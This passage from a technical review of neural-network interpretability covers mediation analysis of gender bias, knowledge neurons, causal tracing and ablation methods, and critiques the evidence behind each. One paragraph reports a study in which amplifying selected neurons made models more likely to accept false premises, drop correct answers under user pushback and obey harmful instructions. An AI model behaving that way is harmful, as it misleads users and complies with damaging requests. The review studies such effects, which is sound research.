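In the invented example, the direct effect of 88.1 and the indirect effect of 0.05 fall short of the total of 92.6 by about 4.4. The neuron multiplies y by 1.05 in both sentences, but this adds only 0.007 when y is 0.14, and 0.62 when y is 13.1. The two effects add up to the total only if changing the mediator changes the outcome by the same amount under both inputs:

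y(man) − y(man, neuron at its "nurse" value) = y(nurse, neuron at its "man" value) − y(nurse)

Statisticians call this the absence of interaction between the input and the mediator. Pearl explains that it holds in linear systems because reversing a change has an equal and opposite effect. When there is an interaction, researchers can report it separately. *Causal mediation analysis*, a guide for health researchers, divides the total effect into four parts, due to mediation alone, interaction alone, both, and neither. The missing 4.4 belongs to the part due to both mediation and interaction.

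Multiplying is more natural on a ratio scale. In the example, 1.05 × 89.1 ≈ 93.6, which is the total effect plus one. Medical researchers also multiply when they work with odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its alternative. For instance, *A unified mediation analysis framework for integrative cancer proteogenomics with clinical outcomes* defines the total effect on the odds scale as the product of the direct and indirect effects.

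Vig and colleagues nevertheless found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to approximately the total effect, which they call surprising in such a nonlinear model. When they plotted one side of the no-interaction condition against the other, the points followed a line with a slope of 1.04 and some scatter (R² = 0.78). Small effects again explain part of this agreement. If positive direct and indirect effects multiplied to give GPT-2 small's total of 0.249, their sum would differ from it by at most 0.014. In GPT-2 XL, where the total is 1.049, the gap could reach 0.19, so the agreement there is more informative.

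For all neurons together, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect by definition, because swapping every neuron at the profession word has the same effect as changing the word. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero.

### What the choice of sentences determines

The total effect of 92.6 combines bias with ordinary grammatical gender. Suppose GPT-2 had no stereotype about nurses and gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" would still raise y from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1, because a good model of English should give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". Neurons with large indirect effects may therefore encode grammatical gender, which the model needs, as well as stereotypes.

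Vig and colleagues also replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". In GPT-2 medium, the indirect effects were spread much more evenly over the layers than with gendered words. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, but "they" after "The accountant said that" can also refer to several other people.

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues partly repeated the study on GPT-2 small. They used sentences about professions, rather than sentences with ambiguous pronouns, to look for important attention heads, and found them mostly in the last layers instead of the middle ones. All three of their search methods gave this result, and five heads were in the top ten for every method. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice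 of dataset explains the difference from the earlier study. The intervention may also contribute, since they replaced the heads' outputs at the end of the sentence, whereas Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights.

The findings also depend on the type of model. GPT-2 reads from left to right, but masked models such as BERT fill in gaps using the words on both sides, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of two words. Vig and colleagues tried six methods. In the large version of BERT, the average total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method but not another. The neuron results also differed between models, as none of five others, masked or left-to-right, had the steep drop after the embedding that appears in GPT-2.

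A further objection concerns confounders, variables that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, studied which parts of a language model are responsible for toxic answers. Political questions may receive more toxic answers than others, so a component that merely responds to politics can look responsible for toxicity. To correct for this, they gave each prompt q on topic x the weight

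w = f(q) / f(q | x)

where f(q) is how common such a prompt is overall and f(q | x) is how common it is within its topic. Prompts that are typical of their topic count for less, so that in the weighted data the topic no longer predicts the prompt.

After this adjustment, the MLPs in two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, had more similar indirect effects, which suggests that toxicity is less localized than it had seemed. The experiments are preliminary. Fotouhi and colleagues sorted the prompts into only three topics and did not intervene on the MLPs to confirm the new ranking, and only 5% to 8% of the answers were toxic.

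Confounding in this sense is a problem for studies that compare naturally occurring prompts. It does not affect the nurse example, because the experimenter changes only one word in the sentence. But replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a profession and its medical associations as well as changing the gender, and we cannot tell from an indirect effect which of these differences a neuron carries.

### Does locating bias help to reduce it?

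Vig and colleagues hoped that mediation analysis would show where to intervene against bias. Chintam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning selected parts of GPT-2 small on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They then measured bias on three tests. CrowS-Pairs covers gender stereotypes in general, WinoBias covers pronouns that refer to people in different occupations, and the third test uses the profession sentences they had used to locate the heads. They also checked how well the model still predicted ordinary text. The table shows the average improvement over the original model, so negative numbers mean the model got worse.

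| Part trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | −44.2% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% | −12.6% |
| 10 random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | −17.0% |
| 10 heads found by mediation analysis | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | −16.6% |
| 10 heads found by learning a mask | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | −17.5% |

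Training the located heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, while training random heads did not. But on WinoBias, the located heads did no better than random ones, and training the last four attention layers worked much better. Training only a few heads damaged the model's general ability far less than training the whole model, but this was equally true of random heads. The evidence that locating the heads helped therefore comes mainly from one of the three tests.

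Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, studied the same question in models that answer questions about photographs. For example, they asked a model whether a photograph showed a female doctor, then changed "female" to "male" and measured how much the model's tendency to answer "yes" changed. For each layer, they ran the model on the question with the wrong gender and replaced the layer's activations with a mixture containing 40% of the values from the original question.

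In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one set of photographs, while the vision layers examined accounted for about 35% each. These shares are hard to interpret because all the information in the question must pass through each language layer in turn, so completely replacing any one of those layers should reproduce the entire effect. Differences between the language layers must come from how the model responds when a layer is only partly replaced.

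The pattern also depended on the question. In InstructBLIP-7B, the vision layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation, but had the largest effects when it did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a profile depends on the type of prompt as well as the model.

To test whether the indirect effects identify good places to intervene, they weakened the MLP weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time, and measured the change in a bias score. The correlation between a layer's indirect effect and this change was only 0.33. Language layer 16 had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it changed the score by just 0.003. The first vision layer had only half the indirect effect of the last language layer, but weakening either one changed the score by about the same amount (0.183 for the vision layer).

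With only six layers, the correlation is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the vision layers may just have made the model worse at processing images, which would change its answers without making it fairer. The result for layer 16 is harder to dismiss, because the same intervention had a large effect in another language layer. It shows that replacing a layer's activations can strongly affect the output even when weakening the layer's weights does little to reduce bias.

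## Neurons tied to facts in language models

Researchers have also asked whether locating a fact in a model, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, helps to change it. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used attribution to choose a few neurons for each fact, then suppressed and amplified them. A year later, another group traced facts to particular layers using a form of mediation analysis and rewrote them there. Both results led to disputes about what the methods had found.

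### A layer that works like a memory

The neurons in question are inside the feed-forward layers, or MLPs. Such a layer receives a list of numbers h for one word and computes

aᵢ = gelu(h · kᵢ)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + ...

Each neuron i has a list of input weights, kᵢ, and a list of output weights, vᵢ. The dot product h · kᵢ is large when the layer's input, h, matches kᵢ. Applying the function gelu to this product gives the neuron's activation, aᵢ. Gelu leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero. The layer then multiplies vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the result to its output.

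Geva and colleagues had compared this to a memory, with kᵢ as the key used to look up the stored value vᵢ. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a neuron active on "Golden Gate Bridge" could strengthen the feature "in San Francisco" through its output weight. Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores its facts this way.

### Choosing the neurons for a fact

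They studied BERT, which fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers and 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, using the probability of the right answer as the output. Hilton and colleagues had scaled all the neurons of a layer together, but the formula of Dai and colleagues moves one neuron from zero to its actual value and keeps the others fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score is then simply

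score of neuron i = P(Dublin) − P(Dublin, with neuron i at zero)

As the formula is written, attribution and single-neuron ablation therefore give the same number, apart from a small error from approximating the integral in 20 steps.

A high-scoring neuron might help with grammar instead of the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared different wordings of the same fact, assuming that the wordings share the neurons for the fact but not the others. They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", with about nine wordings per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred in enough of the prompts for the fact. The threshold started at 70% of the prompts, and they adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between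 two and five. The small number therefore partly results from the procedure and does not by itself show that a fact depends on so few neurons.

Two neurons remained for the capital of Ireland, both in the upper part of the network. The table compares neurons chosen by attribution with a control group. The researchers chose the control group in the same way, but used each neuron's activation as its score.

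| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%, and "Dublin" could easily remain the top answer. The control is stricter than the random neurons in the GPT-J captioning experiment, because it consists of neurons that were certainly active. But the drop after suppression partly follows from how the neurons were scored, since the score already measures what happens when each neuron goes to zero. Doubling is a more independent test, because it takes the neurons' activations beyond the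 range the score covers.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on new sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.485 when a sentence contained both halves of a fact, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", and the answer was blanked out. It was 0.019 when a sentence contained only the first half and a random word was blanked out. This comparison doesn't show whether the neurons respond to the fact or merely to a blank where that answer fits. Individual examples suggest that the neurons are somewhat sensitive to the relation between the two halves, since those for Ireland's capital were more active on sentences that call Dublin the capital than on ones that just describe it as a place to visit.

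In a further experiment, they tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the chosen neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This makes the chosen neurons useful places to intervene, but it is weak evidence that they stored the old fact. Adding a large multiple of a word's embedding will promote that word whenever the neuron is active, whatever the neuron did before. The edits to random neurons may also have failed because those neurons were inactive.

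Erasing a whole relation worked better. Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among the facts of a relation. For four relations, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the missing words, by 37% to 141% on the erased relation but only 1% to 10% on other relations.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from mediation analysis instead of attribution. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right continuation is "Seattle":

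1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter resets one activation to its value from the clean run and lets the later layers continue from there.

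With P for the probability of the right answer, the effects are

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted)

This procedure is called activation patching. The second quantity is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as x₀ and the intact prompt as x₁. The mediator is usually all of a word's activations at one layer, rather than a single neuron as in the GPT-2 gender experiments.

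On 1,000 facts, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. The indirect effect was large in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. It was also large in the middle layers at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject. Restoring the list for this token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLPs' contribution at this token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

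To examine the MLPs' role more closely, the researchers again restored the subject's list at one layer, but held the MLPs that process this token at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the list at the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. The MLPs between the lowest and higher layers must therefore do something essential with the restored information. Meng and colleagues propose that these MLPs look up properties of the subject, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

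Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in the topmost layers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank and so could not have found any at the subject. The two groups also used different kinds of model.

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. It treats the output weights W of one MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the list of neuron activations for the subject. The new value v is an output for this layer, found by optimization, that makes the model give the desired answer. ROME then replaces W with

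W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text and is used to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the fraction and leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value for this subject. In one test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time. The edit can change the output weights of every neuron that is active for the subject, so its success doesn't single out particular neurons.

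### Where information passes and where an edit works

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and compared the tracing effect for each fact and layer with the success of a ROME edit in the same layer. They measured success as

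(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

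These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. One goal was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

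Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, though only some do. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override the others' contributions. ROME optimizes its new value until the answer changes, so the layer it edits need not be the one that supplied the old answer.

They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information about the subject passes during a normal run, whereas editing shows where a new signal can change the answer. Tracing can still help with editing in some ways. For instance, it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But a successful edit does not confirm that the model stored the fact at that place.

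### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that".

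Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is more common before plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

The effect was also too weak to change most answers. In the main test, BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of cases before the intervention and 94.8% after it. For facts, they cite results by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

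ROME changes answers much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits often don't carry over to equivalent statements. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The researchers argue that the MLPs store patterns of word use, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

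The grammar experiment shows that finding a few neurons for something is weak evidence that it is a stored fact, especially when the procedure is designed to find two to five neurons. MLP neurons may still store facts, since a network could use the same mechanism for facts and grammar. The failure with Ottawa also fits the mechanism that Meng and colleagues proposed. If the model looks up properties by subject, an edit stored under "Canada" should not affect a sentence that starts with "Ottawa". The objection therefore counts more against the word "knowledge" than against the idea that the model performs a lookup.

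Niu and colleagues agree with the tracing results of Hase and colleagues, but not with their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism better may not help to change its behaviour. They think editing has limited success because it changes only the MLPs, and that understanding the role of attention as well could still lead to better control.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

The attribution method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find and strengthen neurons that help a model recognize social bias. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) searched for neurons tied to facts in a model that handles images and text, and tested them by suppressing them. Suppressing the neurons selected by an earlier method left other facts intact, but also had little effect on the target fact.

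*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the attribution procedure on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model and found largely the same neurons each time, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas one would expect it to fall if these neurons stored the fact. The paper concludes that they steer the output towards common function words, and that integrated gradients picks out neurons that influence the answer but need not store the fact.

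In BERT, by contrast, facts of different relations shared almost no neurons. The rise is also puzzling, because if a neuron has a positive score under the one-at-a-time formula, setting it alone to zero must lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly, or the two studies calculated or ranked the scores differently.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a person, place or other named thing instead of a single fact. They took 200 well-known names and put each into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They then ranked all MLP neurons at the last token of the name by

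score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

after rescaling each neuron's activations by its usual mean and spread. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly and steadily, whatever the prompt asks about the person. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

To suppress a neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, a normalized measure of the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective damage. This is a stronger intervention than removing a neuron, because it reverses the neuron's effect on the network. The results don't show how well the model would recall the facts if the neuron were silent.

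They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average internal state of many names, and then activating one neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model had the right answer among its five most likely next tokens when given the real name. With the matching neuron activated, the right answer was in the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another name's neuron and 1.8% for the average state alone. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each name, which makes the result somewhat optimistic, but the gap is very large.

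Yona and colleagues usually found the same neuron for Obama when they misspelled his name, and for Paris when they wrote it in other languages. However, Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the team measured activations at the end of the name, so some of these neurons may respond partly to the word itself. In models from other families, the causal effects were weaker and less consistent.

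These neurons seem to identify the subject and give later layers access to facts about it. They don't have to store those facts themselves, which fits the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed.

### Neurons for invented answers

Some recent studies look for neurons that are active when a model makes up an answer, which researchers call hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured a neuron's contribution as the size of its output divided by the size of the whole layer's output:

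contribution of neuron i = ‖aᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖output‖

A simple classifier, trained with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero, then learned to recognize wrong answers from these contributions. The neurons with positive weights, fewer than 1 in 1,000, are the "H-neurons". On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons.

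Unlike the score for knowledge neurons, this measure ignores the neuron's effect on the answer, so changing the neuron's activation tests that effect separately. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as reflecting a general tendency to comply, of which inventing an answer is one example. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

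Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested control directly in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using four models and four sets of medical questions. Their classifiers detected wrong answers fairly well, with AUROC values of 0.77 to 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the choice of neurons mattered only in small sets. With about 300 neurons, randomly chosen neurons worked as well as those that best separated right from wrong answers.

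Altering the selected neurons changed the models' output only slightly more than altering random ones, by 0.012 compared with 0.008 on average, and the difference could be due to chance. The targeted intervention was not significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have missed a real effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage either. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened in only one layer at a time, so changes across several layers might still work.

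In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original search on two small models. They too could detect wrong answers. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after interventions on the selected neurons (seven in one model and nine in the other).

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons instead |
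|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the drop after suppression was statistically significant in both models. But that test compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with intervening on random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons produced a drop of 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the "hallucination neurons". That name also doesn't fit the result well, since switching the neurons off made the answers slightly worse.

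The list of neurons was also unstable. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

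## What attribution, ablation and indirect effects each measure

In all seven cases, researchers asked which parts of a network matter, but they altered different things and compared different runs. The table shows the main steps in each case. Facts have two rows because the knowledge-neuron and causal-tracing studies used different interventions.

| Case | What was altered | What replaced it | Output measured | Inputs |
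|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in image classifiers | One or more neurons | Zero, sometimes the mean | Accuracy, overall or on one class | Labelled photographs |
| GAN Dissection | A set of neurons | Zero in one run, a constant k in the other | Whether an object appears | Generated images |
| Activation Atlas | Nothing for the labels on the map; the photograph in the test | A pasted patch, such as a baseball | Predicted class | 1,000 photographs for each of ten patches |
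| Understanding RL Vision | Nothing for the attributions; the next layer's weights in the test | Zero along one direction | Levels failed, by cause of death | 10,000 game levels |
| Multimodal Neurons | Nothing for the emotion recipes; the photograph in the attacks | Printed text, such as "trash" | Predicted class | 1,000 photographs |
| Gender bias in GPT-2 | A word, a neuron or both | "Man" for "nurse"; the neuron's value with the other word | Ratio of two pronoun probabilities | 2,873 prompts |
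| Knowledge neurons | A few neurons | Zero, or twice the value | Probability of the right answer | Prompts for 27,738 facts |
| Causal tracing | The subject's embedding, then one activation | Noise, then the value without noise | Probability of the right answer | 1,000 facts |

The tests with pasted patches and printed words measure total effects, not the effect of any particular neuron. In CoinRun, the edited weights stay in place for a whole level, and one bad jump changes every image the agent receives afterwards, so the death counts include consequences that a single run of the network would not show.

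The other tests set neurons to chosen values, but the values differ. Let L(x, h) be the output for input x when an experimenter sets one neuron to h, and let a be the neuron's natural value on x. With a₀ and a₁ for its natural values on two inputs x₀ and x₁, the comparisons are

- zero ablation: L(x, a) − L(x, 0)
- GAN Dissection: L(x, k) − L(x, 0), averaged over images
- indirect effect: L(x₀, a₁) − L(x₀, a₀)

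Bau and colleagues compare two forced values, so the unit's natural value does not appear in the formula. Vig and colleagues compare the values that a neuron takes on two inputs, then divide by the original output. Suppose that L(x, h) = 2h, the neuron's value is 3 with "nurse" and 4 with "man", and the forced values are 0 and k = 5. On the "nurse" sentence, zero ablation gives 6, the comparison of forced values gives 10, and the indirect effect is 2 before the division. If the neuron's value were 3 in both sentences, the first two results would stay the same and the indirect effect would be zero. An experimenter could still use such a neuron to change the output, although it carries none of the difference between the sentences.

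The comparison of forced values is the useful one for adding doors to churches, but it does not explain why the generator gave one church a door and another none. Measuring an indirect effect could help explain that difference. The experimenter would set the door units in the second church to their values in the first.

### A gradient as an estimate of an ablation

Gradient times activation leaves the network unaltered, yet it estimates what zero ablation would do. Keep the input fixed and write L(h) for the output as a function of one neuron. Near the actual value a, a straight line with slope L′(a) approximates this function:

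L(h) ≈ L(a) + (h − a) × L′(a)

Setting h to zero gives L(0) ≈ L(a) − a × L′(a), and therefore

L(a) − L(0) ≈ a × L′(a)

The left side is the effect of zero ablation, and the right side is gradient times activation. The two are equal if L is a straight line between 0 and a. For a smooth curve, the exact relation is

L(a) − L(0) = a × L′(a) − (a²/2) × L″(c)

where L″ is the rate at which the slope changes and c is some point between 0 and a. For a given curvature, the error grows with the square of the activation, so the estimate is riskiest for the most active neurons.

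The same argument works for any replacement value r:

L(a) − L(r) ≈ (a − r) × L′(a)

This estimates the effect of mean ablation when r is the neuron's mean, and of activation patching when r is the neuron's value on another input. Ordinary gradient times activation therefore implicitly uses a replacement value of zero, even though no activation is actually replaced.

Gradient times activation uses a straight-line approximation, which fails badly when a function levels off. For example, f = min(1, h) rises with h until it reaches 1, then stays there. At h = 3 the slope is zero, so gradient times activation is 0, but setting h to zero lowers f from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between h = 0 and h = 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of that range and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as the effect of ablation.

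### Neurons that back each other up, and neurons that need each other

With two neurons, even exact ablation can mislead. Let both neurons, a and b, have the value 1, and consider two functions:

- f = min(1, a + b), for which either neuron is enough
- f = max(0, a + b − 1), for which both are necessary

Both functions equal 1 at this point and 0 when both neurons are at zero. The table compares five ways of measuring the neurons' importance.

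| Measure | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 each | 1 each |
| Setting one neuron to zero | 0 each | 1 each |
| Setting both neurons to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both scaled together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Starting with both at zero and restoring one | 1 each | 0 each |

If either neuron is enough on its own, ablating them one at a time shows no effect. When both are necessary, each single ablation gives the full joint effect, so the two scores add up to twice that effect. Integrated gradients always divides the joint effect correctly, as do the Shapley scores that Ghorbani and Zou used. But integrated gradients gives the same answer in both columns, so you can't tell from its scores whether either neuron is enough or both are necessary.

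Ablating a neuron and restoring it can give opposite results because they test different things. Ablation tests whether the neuron is necessary when everything else works normally. Restoring the neuron in a run where everything else keeps its altered value tests whether it is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this difference for an idealized model. If several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may change nothing. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

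The ablations in image classifiers remove neurons from a working network, so they tend to miss units that have a backup. The indirect effects in GPT-2 and in causal tracing are measured by inserting one value into a run on the other input. This method can detect units with a backup but may miss those that only work together. If two studies disagree about how many neurons matter, the direction of the intervention could be the reason.

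### What to put in the neuron's place

Suppose that f = h + c, where c is a neuron whose value is 5 on every input. Setting c to zero lowers f by 5, and both gradient times activation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give c a score of 5. Replacing c with its mean leaves f unchanged, and the indirect effect of c is zero for every pair of inputs. Both sets of results are correct, because the later layers may well rely on the constant even though it carries no information about the input.

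Real models contain neurons with a similar problem. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule and measured how much ablating them reduced a language model's accuracy. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the drops from zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in these models were very close to zero, so the two methods did almost the same thing. In GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

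Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. If an experimenter replaces a value from a sentence about Mary with one from a sentence about Alice, the model loses information about Mary and may also receive false information that the sentence is about Alice. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

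To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[loss between the altered and the original output]

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage from a mixture cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant in it. Any additional damage from using zero, the mean or a random value must therefore come from spoofing.

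The comparison used GPT-2 small and a common test called indirect object identification. The prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". The components were attention heads and MLPs. The counterfactual input was the same sentence with other names chosen at random, so the last row is a form of activation patching.

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement | Damage from optimal constant as a share of damage from this method (median) |
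|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value from the counterfactual input | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, using the optimal constant instead of zero avoided about nine tenths of the damage, even though both remove all information about the input. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual replacement. These results come from one task in a small model, but they are a reason to distrust the exact effect sizes in older zero-ablation studies.

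The optimal constant has a bias of its own, because it is chosen for a particular task. A component might only signal that the sentence is about giving something to somebody. Its value would be almost the same for every prompt in the test, so a constant could replace it with little effect and the component would seem unimportant. Mean ablation has the same bias when the mean covers only one task's prompts.

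Counterfactual replacement also does more than delete information. Suppose a neuron is at +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and the output is proportional to its value. Replacing +1 with the mean of 0 removes the evidence for the first answer. Replacing it with −1 also adds evidence for the second, so the output changes twice as much. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared replacement with zero, the mean and a value from another prompt on 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small, using prompts about facts. The first layer's MLP ranked highest under all three. But in the two groups the paper examined most closely, the value from another prompt had a larger effect than zero or the mean. The paper interprets this as a sign that these groups carry the content that distinguishes one prompt from another.

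### Noise, swapped words and the measure of the output

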